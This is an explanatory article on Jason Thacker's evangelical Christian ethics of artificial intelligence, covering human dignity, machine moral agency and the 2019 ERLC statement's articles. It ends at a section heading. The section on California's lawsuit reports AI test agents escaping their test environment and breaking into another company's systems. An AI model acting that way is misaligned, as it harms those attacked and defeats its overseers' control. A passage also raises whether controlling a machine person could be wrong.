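# Jason Thacker's evangelical Christian ethics of artificial intelligence

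## Who is Jason Thacker, and where does his ethics start?

Jason Thacker is an American Christian ethicist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and digital technology, mostly for evangelical readers. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal faith in Jesus Christ and take the Bible as the final authority on belief and conduct. Thacker teaches philosophy and ethics at Boyce College in Louisville, Kentucky, and works for the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy and ethics agency of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC). He led the drafting of two group statements on AI in 2019 and 2026 and wrote a popular book, *The Age of AI* (2020). His main claim is that human worth comes from God, not from anything people can do. He concludes that no machine can share that worth and that only people are responsible for what machines do.

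### Career and writings

Thacker came to AI ethics from communications. His first degree was in communication studies at the University of Tennessee, according to Boyce College's *Jason Thacker*, and he has worked at the ERLC since 2014. When the first AI statement came out in April 2019, he was the agency's creative director and an associate research fellow, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). Christianity Today (2020) reported that the ERLC made him its chair of research in technology after *The Age of AI* appeared. He taught at Boyce as an adjunct from the fall of 2021, joined the faculty in June 2023, and finished a doctorate at The Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in 2025.

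He now also directs the ERLC's Research Institute and is a senior fellow in bioethics. His ERLC staff biography, *Jason Thacker*, lists abortion, reproductive technologies, euthanasia and end-of-life decisions among his subjects. Anyone who bases arguments about abortion and euthanasia on human worth needs an account of that worth that covers an unborn child and a dying patient, and Thacker uses the same account in his arguments about computers.

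His main works on technology, with the dates of the earlier books as the Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper, gives them:

- April 2019: "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" (from here on, the 2019 Statement), twelve articles with many signatories, released by the ERLC. Thacker was project leader and lead drafter.
- 2020: *The Age of AI*, which expands on the themes of the 2019 Statement.
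- 2022: *Following Jesus in a Digital Age*.
- 2023: *Track*, a guide to social media for students, and *The Digital Public Square*, a volume of essays that he edited.
- 2024: *Defining Humanity Down*, an article in the *Journal of Christian Legal Thought* and his fullest short account of what makes human beings human.
- 2025: *Whatever Is Done in Secret* (2025), his dissertation, in which he argues for a right to privacy.
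- June 2026: the Brentwood Statement, on AI in Christian ministry. Thacker was again lead drafter, but it is a statement by Southern Baptist leaders in an effort led by Lifeway Christian Resources, as Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry*, reported.

The two statements represent the views of everyone who signed them, so they are weaker evidence of Thacker's own views than the books and articles are.

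### The Southern Baptist setting

The Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. More than 11,000 "messengers", as Baptists call delegates, came to its June 2026 meeting in Orlando, according to Good Morning America. Baptists see their churches as self-governing, not as branches of a head office that sets their doctrine. In the SBC's *Resolution On The Autonomy Of Baptist Churches And General*, messengers described each congregation as having full authority over its own affairs, free from coercion by other churches or by any general Baptist body. Churches cooperate through the SBC voluntarily, mainly to pay for missions, education and charitable work.

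A resolution, the usual way for an annual meeting to voice a moral opinion, therefore doesn't bind local churches. The Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings* states that a resolution expresses only the views of the messengers who were in the room, directs no money and cannot govern the policies of any local church. Messengers who want an SBC agency to do something have to bring a motion instead, as The Baptist Paper's *How SBC resolutions work* (2021) explains. A congregation can choose to adopt a text itself, and The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, notes that many have done so with the Baptist Faith & Message, the SBC's confession of faith. The Convention cannot run its churches, but it does have some say over which ones belong to it. At the Orlando meeting, messengers advanced a formal ban on women pastors, which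 needs a second two-thirds vote in 2027.

The 2019 *Evangelical Statement of Principles* has, if anything, less formal force than a resolution. No annual meeting enacted it, and according to a note above the signatures, the signers' titles and institutions are listed for identification and do not necessarily imply the institution's agreement. When Thacker drafts a text like this, its influence on a Baptist church depends on whether the pastor and members find it persuasive.

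In June 2025, messengers from the ERLC's own denomination met in Dallas and considered proposals to abolish the agency but did not pass them, according to Christianity Today's *SBC Proposals to Abolish ERLC, Amend Constitution Don’t Pass* (2025). In April 2026, the ERLC's trustees unanimously elected Evan Lenow as its new president, according to Barkley's *ERLC trustees name Evan Lenow next president* (2026).

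### Reasoning from a Bible that never mentions AI

A shared view of the Bible holds this loose network together. The 2019 Statement appeals in its preamble to "the inerrant and infallible Word of God". *Inerrant* means without error, and *infallible* means unable to mislead. For people who believe this, a clear biblical teaching settles a moral question.

Thacker says at the start of *The Age of AI* that the Bible has no plain teaching on AI. He therefore begins with two broader questions, what it means to be human and what technology is. He answers both largely from the first chapters of Genesis, then reasons from those answers to particular cases. In an article on internet privacy for Radical, an evangelical ministry, he urges readers to treat the Bible "not as our answer book but as a guide".

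The method leaves a good deal open. In *Why Christians Should Care about Artificial Intelligence*, another piece for the same ministry, Thacker discusses facial recognition, automation, medicine and military technology, and expects sincere, Bible-believing Christians to disagree about some of them. He doesn't expect them to disagree about human dignity, by which he means the worth God gives every human being. He is far surer of his starting points than of his verdict on any particular technology, so a reader who wants to challenge him should probably begin with those starting points.

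### The image of God

The most important of them comes from Genesis 1:26–28. God says, "Let us make man in our image, after our likeness", creates human beings male and female, blesses them, and tells them to multiply, fill the earth, subdue it and rule over the animals. The chapter describes no other creature this way. Theologians call this teaching the image of God, or *imago Dei* in Latin. Genesis does not explain what the likeness is, and Christians have long argued about it.

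Most of their answers fall into three families, which Herzfeld, in *Theology and Technology*, an entry in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, sets out:

- *Capacities.* The image is something in human nature, usually reason. The early Church Fathers leaned this way, following Aristotle, who had separated humans from animals by their power to reason.
- *Role.* The image is a job, that of ruling the earth as God's deputy. The biblical scholar Gerhard von Rad compared it to the practice of ancient kings, who put up statues of themselves in provinces where they could not appear in person.
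- *Relationship.* The image lies in living with God and with other people. The Swiss theologian Karl Barth drew this from two details of the passage: God speaks in the plural ("Let us"), and creates a plurality, male and female.

Reason had the early lead, and by the twentieth century role and relationship had overtaken it.

Thacker thinks that all three contain something true but that none will do as a definition. In *Defining Humanity Down* (2024) he tests each in much the same way, by asking whether it covers every human being. If the image is reason, people who are too young, too ill or too disabled to reason may not have it. He mentions the philosopher John Rawls's well-known attempt to solve this problem with a "range property", which everyone within a certain range has equally, however much their abilities differ, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. Thacker does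 not rebut Rawls, but some people may still fall outside the range. Relationship fails the same test, because some people can form only limited relationships or none at all.

Thacker is most sympathetic to the reading of the image of God as a role. He thinks it rightly emphasizes that human beings are moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly and be held to account, and he accepts that ruling on God's behalf is a main point of the chapter. But he objects that this reading bases a person's dignity on what the person does. He cites the theologian Ryan Peterson, who holds that identity and function depend on each other but are not the same.

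Thacker therefore relies on a fourth reading, in which the image is a *status*. God confers it on every human being, and it neither grows with ability nor shrinks with the loss of it. In his own words, from *You Are Not a Machine*, it is "not based on our capacity, attributes, functions or contributions to others", and he adds that nothing can change it. The dissertation abstract has the same idea under the name of a "holistic status-based approach". As for who holds the status, he follows the Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann, who made biological membership of the human race the one criterion for being a person. (One sentence in the 2024 article, as printed, has dignity resting on "the mere presence" of human attributes. Everything around it argues the opposite, so a "not" has almost certainly dropped out.)

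Some readers will feel that a status explains very little about human worth, and Thacker expects this objection. He answers with a line from C. S. Lewis to the effect that nobody can go on seeing through things forever, because at some point there has to be something there to see. That is a fair reply, but it would defend any account of human worth, including one that treats reason as the final explanation. Thacker chooses status because of his reading of Genesis and his conviction that no human being may be left out.

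*The Age of AI* has a rather different emphasis. In its first chapter, Thacker asks what makes humanity unique and answers that God gave people "specific jobs and responsibilities", along with minds and bodies to do them. He writes that beavers build dams and termites build towers fifteen feet high, but neither can design and create as people do. Those pages alone suggest that he defends the role reading, with some capacities added. The positions can be reconciled, because in 2024 he calls all three older readings (reason, relationship and rule) *implications* of the image. The status normally leads to them, but a person who lacks them still has the status. Still, his emphasis seems to have shifted between 2020 and 2024, while machines became much better at things on the list of capacities. Thacker remarks in the 2024 article that each generation tends to define the image by the challenges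 it faces, and this fits his own case quite well.

### Work before the Fall, and after it

The blessing in Genesis 1:28 is also a command, and in Genesis 2:15 God puts the first man in the garden of Eden "to work it and keep it". Thacker takes working the ground to mean doing whatever job one has with the abilities God has given, as a plumber, a designer, a student or a parent. Since people have to make things to do their jobs, toolmaking falls under the command as well, and he defines technology as "a tool that helps us live out our God-given callings".

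In Genesis, God gives the command before the Fall, so work is not a punishment, and tools such as hammers and computers are not symptoms of human sinfulness. A Christian who accepts this has no reason to be suspicious of AI merely because it is new or powerful. The 2019 Statement goes further in its second article, which says that using AI in line with God's moral will is an example of obedience to the command to steward creation.

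The words "subdue" and "dominion" have drawn criticism. Herzfeld recounts the historian Lynn White's 1967 charge that Christianity helped cause the ecological crisis by licensing unlimited mastery over nature. Von Rad thought the writer of Genesis meant nearly the opposite, that humans are called to help God hold back chaos. The theologian Philip Hefner went further and called humans "created co-creators" with God, a phrase that some Christians think comes too close to claiming equality with him. Thacker's language of dominion and stewardship "on behalf of God" puts him near von Rad. On this view, humans have real authority, but it belongs to God and they must answer for how they use it.

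Thacker considers toolmaking good and traces the harm that tools do to Genesis 3, where Adam and Eve disobey God and so damage human nature and the rest of creation. Christians call this event the Fall; Thacker's heading for it in *The Age of AI* is "The Rebellion". The Fall affects technology in two ways. Things stop working as they should, so even well-meant work runs into failures and unintended consequences. People's purposes also become corrupt, so they use tools to hurt others, to keep God at a distance and to feel more important than they are. People can still invent things because they keep the image of God.

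Thacker blames people rather than their tools. "Our tools did not rebel. We did," he writes in *What Does the Bible Say about Technology?*, an extract adapted from the book. His example is Cain, who murders his brother Abel in Genesis 4. Both brothers used tools to farm or to tend animals, and Cain turned his God-given strength against another human being. Herzfeld reads the same story as one about technology and social conflict, in which a new way of getting food helps break the bond between the brothers. Thacker places the fault with Cain, but he also denies that tools are morally neutral, because they change the people who use them.

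He reasons about today's technology in the same way. He writes that governments in China, Russia, North Korea and Egypt have used facial recognition to control political dissidents. The same technology can help police identify criminals and let a customer at a KFC in China pay for a meal by smiling at a camera.

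## Why does he hold that no machine can have dignity or moral responsibility?

Thacker blames Cain for Abel's death, not Cain's farm tools. Farm tools are an easy case because nobody thinks they make decisions. But AI systems make plans and act on them, so people have begun to ask whether a machine could ever have the worth of a person or be blamed when something goes wrong. The 2019 Statement answers no to both questions, for all present and future machines. Its case about worth is stronger than its case about blame.

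### The two arguments, step by step

The Statement is a list of affirmations and denials with Bible references attached, so readers have to assemble the reasoning themselves. On worth, Articles 1 and 12 come to this:

1. God created every human being in his image, with equal worth and dignity.
2. That worth comes from what God did. Nobody earns it by performing well or loses it by performing badly.
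3. Only God can give his image, and he gave it to human beings alone.
4. Engineers can give a machine abilities, but they cannot give it God's image.
5. So no machine will ever equal a human being in worth, however able it becomes.

The conclusion is in Article 12, where the signers deny that AI will ever reach "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image bearers". The word "coequal" would allow a machine to matter in some lesser way, just as most Christians think a dog is worth less than a person but still think it wrong to torture one. Nothing else in the Statement suggests that the drafters had this in mind.

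The second step is clearest in the SBC's 2023 resolution on AI, which the ERLC reprints with the Statement in *The Work of Our Hands*, its guide to AI for churches. The messengers complained that society grounds its idea of humanity "merely in human capacities rather than in divinely granted ontological status". *Ontological* means concerning what something is, rather than what it does.

On responsibility, Articles 1 and 3 give a second argument:

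1. God made human beings moral agents.
2. Technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility".
3. God will judge only human beings, both for their own actions and for those of the tools they create.
4. So people cannot hand their responsibility over to any AI, now or later.

The signers still affirm using AI to inform moral decisions, because it processes data well. A surgeon could ask a program which of two patients is more likely to survive an operation, but she would remain morally responsible for her choice.

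The ERLC explained its worries in an essay on why evangelicals needed a statement at all. The essay begins with Google, which in 2018 dropped a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video with AI after its employees protested, and then published a set of AI principles. The ERLC took the principles as a sign that the company had no settled ethic to work from. It traced the wider problem to materialism, the belief that people are nothing more than matter. If that were true, the ERLC argued, a person's value would depend on economic usefulness, and some people would be worth more than others. This argument is incomplete, because many people who believe in nothing beyond matter also believe in equal human rights, and the essay doesn't argue that they are being inconsistent. Still, it shows that the agency was more worried about people being reduced to the status of machines than about machines gaining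 human status.

### What the argument gains

Thacker's account protects newborns and people with severe disabilities, whose cases led him to reject reason, relationship and role as definitions of the image of God.

His account also holds up as machines improve. In an interview with Chamberlain in *ChatGPT and Christian Ethics*, Thacker said that for generations people had taken being human to mean thinking, creating and performing complex tasks, and that machines now do some of these things. Anyone who bases worth on such abilities must drop each one that a machine acquires, or else accept that machines can have worth too. Thacker can accept that machines might gain all of these abilities, because he doesn't base worth on them. The 2019 Statement already concedes much of this in Article 12, which predicts that AI will "far surpass many human abilities". In his article for Radical, Thacker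 wrote that humanity will probably always have the superior intellect. That prediction now looks doubtful, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Two weak points

The objections here are an editorial assessment and do not come from a published critic of Thacker.

Thacker's argument about worth depends on revelation, meaning what God has made known, here through the Bible. A reader who doesn't believe Genesis has no reason to grant that God made anyone in his image. If she already believes in equal human worth, she should still be troubled by Thacker's point that every account based on ability leaves some human beings out. But that point shows only that worth doesn't come from the abilities on his list. Without appealing to God, she could base worth on membership of the human species, or on the capacity to suffer, which would include many animals and perhaps, one day, a machine.

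Believers face a subtler difficulty, because in Genesis God makes human beings in his image but does not promise never to give comparable worth to anything else. If worth doesn't depend on ability, nobody can prove that a machine lacks it by pointing to what the machine can't do. Only revelation is left as evidence, and Thacker himself grants that the Bible has no plain teaching on AI. Christians who read Genesis as reserving the image for humans will think that is enough. But their conclusion about machines is still an inference, and Article 12 makes a strong claim for an inference by using the word "ever".

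The argument about responsibility has a different gap, because showing that machines lack human worth doesn't establish that they lack moral agency. On Thacker's view a newborn has all the worth of an adult, yet nobody blames a newborn for anything, so worth doesn't depend on agency. Christians have also traditionally believed that God judges fallen angels (2 Peter 2:4 is one source), and angels are not human. Article 3's statement that "only humanity will be judged by God" presumably means humanity as opposed to its tools. But if an angel can do wrong without bearing the image of God, the lack of that image can't settle whether a machine could.

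Moral agency looks much more like an ability. Children grow into it, and illness can take it away. Anyone who wants to deny it to machines has to specify which abilities a moral agent needs and explain why no machine could have them. Article 3 denies machines moral agency without making this argument. The first Bible passage it lists, Romans 2:6–8, is about God repaying each person for what he or she has done. That supports human responsibility, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could be responsible too.

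### Thacker's fuller case

Thacker gives a fuller argument in his own 2024 article, where he calls AI tools "mere objects" that neither know nor understand what they are doing. He draws on Spaemann, the philosopher whose criterion for being a person he adopts. Spaemann granted that computers already outperformed people at many intellectual tasks, but he still thought it made sense to deny that a computer thinks, because it doesn't know that it is thinking and has no experience of doing so. He distinguished *someone*, a subject with an inner life, from *something*, an object, and Thacker puts every machine in the second category.

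These remarks contain most of the argument that Article 3 lacks. A moral agent has to understand what it is doing, understanding requires awareness, and machines have no awareness, so machines are not moral agents. The argument is respectable, and it explains why a spreadsheet that produces a ruinous error has done nothing wrong. It is also consistent with Thacker's account of dignity, because agency can depend on awareness even if worth does not. For Thacker, a patient in a coma is still someone, even though she doesn't know that she is thinking.

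The weak step in Thacker's argument is the claim that machines have no awareness. He does not explain how he knows this about present machines, let alone future ones. Better performance can't refute the claim, since a machine might in principle do anything a person does and experience nothing. It is also hard to see what observation would confirm it.

He does argue that machines are unlikely ever to match people, because human beings are spiritual as well as material. He calls AI with the full breadth of human intelligence "likely not even possible". That is more cautious than Article 3, which covers every form of AI "that will ever be created". The argument also needs the premise that only a being with a spirit can be a moral agent. Many Christians would accept that premise, and the denial of machine agency would then follow, but it would rest on a doctrine about the soul that Article 3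 does not mention.

Thacker also distrusts the words people use for AI. When OpenAI released a model with a "reason" feature in September 2024, he objected to the label and noticed its light bulb icon. He thinks such language misdescribes what the machine is doing and encourages people to see themselves as machines. The ERLC guide similarly warns about chatbots that call themselves "I" and "me". A program that learns from human writing will tend to sound human, which is a good reason not to take a chatbot's word that it has feelings but doesn't prove that it has none.

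### Is a self-driving car a moral agent?

The explainer that the ERLC published with the Statement in 2019 classes self-driving cars as "artificial moral agents", although according to Article 3, technology "is not a moral agent".

The explainer gives the example of a car with one passenger that comes round a bend toward three people in the road. It can hit them, or it can swerve into a wall and kill the passenger. According to the explainer, human beings must decide whether such cars should always minimize deaths or put their passengers first. Suppose the manufacturer chose to minimize deaths, and the car hits the wall. The car did the steering, but it was following a rule that people had chosen long before, and those people have to defend the rule to the passenger's family.

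On this reading, "artificial moral agent" means only a machine whose behavior has moral consequences and follows standards that people have set. Article 3 is about moral agents in the full sense, meaning beings that can deserve blame. The explainer and the Statement are then consistent, although the ERLC could have picked a better term.

Machine learning, which the explainer itself illustrates with self-driving cars, makes the example harder because a system that learns from data may swerve for reasons no engineer wrote down. A Religion News Service article on AI and responsibility places such systems in an uncomfortable middle ground between moral agents and ordinary tools. It argues that a self-driving taxi almost certainly can't shape its own values, so it fails a test that most theorists set for moral agents. Yet it may also be hard to find a person to blame for what the taxi did, a problem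 philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

Article 3 leaves no room for such a gap, because its signers claim that God will judge people for the actions of "the tools we create". They need this claim because a person isn't necessarily to blame whenever a machine isn't. When lightning kills a hiker, nobody is to blame. Read strictly, the claim makes engineers guilty of harms they could not have foreseen, which seems unjust. It is more plausible that they must answer for the care they took in training, testing and releasing the car. The Statement doesn't specify which it means.

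### Two rival accounts of personhood

Thacker reaches his conclusions about machines by starting from God. Other writers start from what machines can do, or from what societies need.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, takes the first of these approaches and proposes three conditions that an AI system must meet to be a person:

- *Agency.* It adapts its behavior to pursue coherent goals across many different settings, so that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and aims.
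- *Theory of mind.* It has beliefs about what others believe, and can use them to communicate in language.
- *Self-awareness.* It knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by looking inward, and can reflect on its own goals and change them.

Ward thinks all three are necessary but doubts that they are sufficient. He finds the evidence on current systems inconclusive. Language models sometimes beat people on psychologists' tests of theory of mind, but small changes in the prompt can change the results. Researchers found that models trained to make risky choices could describe this tendency, although the training data contained no description of it. Ward knew of no tests of whether a model can reflect on its own goals and revise them.

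This is the sort of argument about abilities that Article 3 needs. Ward's last kind of self-awareness is close to the ability to shape one's own values, which the self-driving taxi lacks. If machines don't have it, that is a good reason to think they are not yet moral agents, but it doesn't show that they never will be. A strong result on a future test would count against Thacker's position.

Thacker could reply by applying Ward's conditions to people. A newborn has no beliefs about other people's beliefs and can't reflect on its goals, so by Ward's standard it would not be a person. Ward proposes his conditions for AI, but he takes them from general theories of what a person is, so the objection has some force. It is weaker because Ward doesn't treat non-persons as worthless. He points out that the law already protects animals that nobody regards as persons. The two men differ most over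 what would follow if a machine did meet the conditions. Ward suggests that it might then be wrong to keep trying to control it, whereas the signers of Article 1 reserve dominion over creation for humanity, whatever machines become able to do.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think the search for conditions for personhood is a mistake. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because doing so is useful, and they believe societies can grant some of these without the others. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused when the owner is out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognize that the local Māori regard it as an ancestor. Neither required anyone to believe that a ship or a river is conscious.

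Leibo and colleagues' best case for doing something similar with AI is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers. The owner dies, but the program keeps running and years later harms somebody. On Thacker's view the owner still has to answer to God, but that does little to help the victim. Leibo and colleagues would let a court seize the program's funds or shut it down, much as it would a ship.

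Thacker and Leibo's group both hold, against Ward, that personhood is a status somebody confers and not a set of abilities. Thacker thinks God confers it, so no government can revoke it. Leibo's group thinks the community confers it, and they apply this to moral as well as legal personhood. On their account, a society that stopped treating disabled people as full persons would be making a bad choice but not a factual mistake. Thacker can insist that it would be wrong about a fact, which is probably the best reason to prefer his view, for those who can believe it.

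The two may differ less in practice about machines than they seem to. Selling a ship to pay a debt doesn't imply that the ship is guilty. A court could likewise take money from an ownerless program without implying that it is guilty. Article 3 doesn't clearly rule this out, as long as people don't use the program's legal status to escape their own responsibility.

### California's suit against OpenAI

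A lawsuit in November 2026 tested in practice the claim that blame stays with people. California sued OpenAI because AI agents the company was testing had escaped their test environment in July and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told journalists he rejected the notion "that we can pass off the blame to machines". The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI's reply, quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, doesn't blame the agents either. The company objects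 that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

All this fits Article 3 well, but Bonta's argument doesn't rely on God or any theory of what machines are. He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and failed to contain them. If that is true, the company would be at fault even if its agents were moral agents, just as an officer can be at fault for what his soldiers do. People can be responsible for what AI does whether or not AI is responsible too, so Thacker could give up the most doubtful step in his argument and keep the conclusion he cares about most.

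The suit is also an easy case, because OpenAI both built the models and ran the tests. More often one company develops a model, a second builds it into a product, and a customer gives it instructions. Article 3 mentions the tools that people "create", which points to the developer. The 2023 resolution refers to "development and use", which also covers the other two, but it doesn't specify how much responsibility each party bears. Courts at least have ways to divide responsibility. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The complaint names two OpenAI organizations as defendants, but Article 3 is about the judgment of human beings. It provides no way to decide which engineers, managers and directors would have to answer for the break-in, or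 for how much of it.

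## What does the 2019 evangelical statement allow and forbid?

Articles 4 to 11 of the 2019 Statement cover medicine, bias, sexuality, work, data and privacy, security, war and public policy. The signers accept most of the uses of AI that their readers would already have accepted, and they rule out a few others, such as sexual uses and torture, without exceptions. They don't commit themselves on some of the hardest questions, including whether a person must approve a killing before a weapon fires.

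### How the ERLC produced it

Thacker developed the five-page text with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019). Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon, reviewed it before publication and signed it. The ERLC released it at an event in Washington. Russell Moore, then the agency's president, warned the audience about "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms", according to Strode's *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (2019).

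About 65 people first signed the statement, according to Christianity Today, and the ERLC now counts more than 70 signers. Signers included J. D. Greear, then president of the SBC, the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw, and Jim Daly, president of the evangelical ministry Focus on the Family. They signed as individuals, and no denomination adopted the text.

The ERLC calls the 2019 statement the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. Churches were slow to take up the subject. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, Presbyterian pastor Christopher Benek said that his own denomination had voted the summer before against a proposal merely to study AI and automation.

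Each article pairs an affirmation with a denial. Some denials are rules about what people should not do with AI, while others state beliefs, such as the denial in Article 4 that anyone but Christ can finally end death and disease.

### Medicine, bias, sexuality and public policy

In Article 4 the signers welcome AI that improves diagnosis and treatment. They want the usual principles of medical ethics to guide it, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's choices and treat people fairly. They also insist that "utilitarian" ways of distributing health care, which aim at the greatest total benefit, must not override the dignity of human life. A hospital could use software to find tumors, but it could not let the software deny a disabled patient a ventilator because her life seemed less useful. It is less clear whether the hospital could rank patients by their chances of survival.

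The signers also reject a worldview in which medical AI is a means of "improving, changing, or completing human beings". They were probably thinking of enhancements such as a brain implant to improve a healthy person's memory. But they reject only the worldview, so a Christian engineer could build such an implant for other reasons.

Article 5 assumes that AI will be biased because people make it. The signers want people to keep checking AI for bias and to use it to find bias in human decisions. For example, a bank could use software to discover that its loan officers turn down too many black applicants, but staff would still need to check the software. The article gives no test for when a difference in treatment is unfair, though the two sides in a discrimination case often disagree about that.

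The signers are strictest about sex. They hold that it belongs only in the marriage of a man and a woman, and in Article 6 they deny that sexual pleasure can justify developing or using AI. That rules out sexual chatbots and sex robots, with no exception for married couples. Moore told The Christian Post that these were among the technologies that worried him.

In Article 11, the signers give the public a role in setting AI policy rather than leaving it to developers or governments. They also forbid anyone to delegate governing authority to AI. A parole board could presumably read a program's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend. But if the board followed the estimate every time, the program would be deciding who goes free, even though the board still issued the decisions. Article 11 does not specify when following a program's advice counts as delegating authority to it.

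### Work

Article 7 does not forbid an employer from replacing its whole accounts department with software. The signers affirm that AI can help people work and make fuller use of their gifts. They say the church has a duty to care for people who lose their jobs and to encourage employers and governments to invest in people. They deny that a person's worth depends only on economic contribution.

The signers' one firm prohibition is that humanity should not use AI as a reason to move toward "lives of pure leisure", even if society becomes rich enough to afford them. This fits Thacker's view that work is not a punishment. But the signers count unpaid service as work, so a laid-off accountant who lives on a government income and looks after her parents is not leading a life of pure leisure. The article therefore leaves room for a universal basic income.

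Benek thought the statement was short-sighted about automation. He cited a McKinsey forecast of 11 to 22% unemployment in the United States by 2030, and noted that 57% of American churches have fewer than 100 members. Even an 11% drop in giving, he argued, could halve the number of churches within a decade. That last figure looks like a guess, since a church that loses income can share a pastor or hire one part-time. But his underlying point is good, because Article 7 makes churches responsible for the unemployed, and churches will have less money to help them if many of their own members lose their jobs at once.

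The ERLC's later guide for churches adds little on layoffs. In one of its scenarios, a business executive, a communications professional and a school principal all feel pressure to bring AI into their workplaces. The guide advises them to talk openly with employers and to ask whether they *should* adopt a tool before asking whether they can, which is not enough guidance for an executive who has to decide whether to cut forty jobs.

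### Data and privacy

In Article 8 the signers treat privacy as an individual right that governments and companies should not violate, "even in the pursuit of the common good". They call consent necessary but not sufficient for the ethical use of data, so a company may still be wrong to use a customer's data to manipulate her after she clicks "I agree". They also reject generative AI that distorts the truth, and they were writing more than three years before ChatGPT made generative AI popular.

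The ERLC guide applies similar principles to a church whose new software stores the details visitors write on a welcome card and can search outside sources for whatever they left blank. The ERLC advises against using the search feature, because visitors never agreed to it and because personal data is hard to remove from a system that has learned from it.

S. Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical and a computational scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, objected to the statement's rule on consent in The Wall Street Journal (2019). His group uses machine learning to study how drugs become toxic and which kidneys surgeons can safely transplant. He wrote that informed consent can ethically be waived in many such studies, and that a religious rule that ignores these waivers could lead to deaths.

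Swamidass is right about the wording. Article 8 calls consent "requisite" and mentions no waivers, and the phrase about the common good seems to rule out the obvious defense of medical research. The best answer to him is in Article 4, where the signers accept the ordinary principles of medical ethics. Ethics committees appeal to those same principles when they waive consent, so a researcher could argue that Article 4 governs her case, though the drafters could have made that argument unnecessary by adding one sentence.

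### Security, and the Uighurs in China

In Article 9, the signers accept the use of AI in policing, intelligence and surveillance. The rule on consent is therefore hard to read as absolute, since detectives don't ask suspects for permission to investigate them. The signers condemn security uses that dehumanize or harm people, or that suppress free expression and other basic rights.

Thacker explained what he had in mind in an article for Christianity Today the same week. His main example was China's treatment of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. In August 2018, he wrote, human rights groups told a United Nations committee that officials had detained more than a million Uighurs for "re-education". He cited reports that officials made Uighurs swear loyalty to the Chinese president and renounce their faith, took their DNA and used AI to track them wherever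 they went. He also described police wearing glasses linked to facial recognition, and cameras that followed ordinary citizens, including Christians.

Thacker calls the Uighurs "image bearers" and asks Christians to speak up for them, as his account of dignity requires. He wants religious freedom for everyone, whether or not they ever become Christians. He later discussed what makes the 2019 Statement particularly Baptist on a podcast with David Zvi Kalman, and this concern for religious liberty is a plausible answer.

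He also disagrees with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has argued that technology favors tyranny because it lets a few people gather all the information. Thacker replies that this will happen only if people allow it, and that Westerners learned about the Uighurs through the internet. The second point is true but doesn't answer Harari, because people abroad can learn about a surveillance system from social media while the people inside it are still being watched.

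Xinjiang is an easy case for Article 9, since officials there single people out for their faith. But Thacker notes that China justifies its cameras as national security, and the signers accept surveillance meant to protect the public. Suppose an American city scans every face at a protest to find one man wanted for robbery. The police are pursuing justice, which Article 9 allows, but also collecting data on thousands of innocent people, some of whom may stay home next time. Articles 8 and 9 together probably count against the scan, but neither mentions a warrant, a time limit on keeping the images or any other safeguard that would settle the matter.

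### An AI-enabled strike

The signers suggest in Article 10 that AI might save lives in war and protect civilians better, and they don't call for a ban on autonomous weapons. They say the use of AI in war must follow love of neighbor and the principles of just war, a long Christian tradition about when and how it is right to fight. They forbid using AI for genocide, terrorism, torture or other war crimes, and they require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables.

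Suppose an army's drone carries software that identifies a truck as a missile launcher. The army could set up the drone in several ways:

- An officer studies the images, and the drone fires only if she approves.
- The drone fires after thirty seconds unless she stops it.
- The drone fires on its own, and officers study the recording the next day.

An officer who must approve the strike or can stop it is clearly exercising oversight. But officers who study the recording the next day are reviewing the strike, and the article requires only oversight *or* review. Read literally, it permits a weapon that picks a target and kills people without anyone's approval. The drafters may not have intended this, but they didn't write that the review has to happen before the strike.

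The signers also deny that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI". This seems to mean that such delegation is impossible, not that a person must choose every target. A commander who lets a drone choose its targets has still acted by sending it out, and the signers would blame him for what it does.

There is a reasonable case for the looser wording, because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to shoot back, and the crew could die if an officer had to approve each shot. The drafters could have made an exception for defense against incoming weapons, but the article treats the ship and the drone the same way.

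Now suppose the truck was carrying farm workers. Just war principles forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but nobody meant to attack any. Article 10 makes "human agents" fully responsible for whatever the system does, but doesn't specify which ones. The commander chose to use the drone, engineers trained the software on too few pictures of farm trucks, and the officer had thirty seconds to notice the mistake. If thirty seconds was too short to check anything, most of the blame should go to whoever set the limit. An army could meet the requirement for oversight with a person who has no real chance to intervene, and then blame her when the system makes a mistake.

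### What the critics objected to

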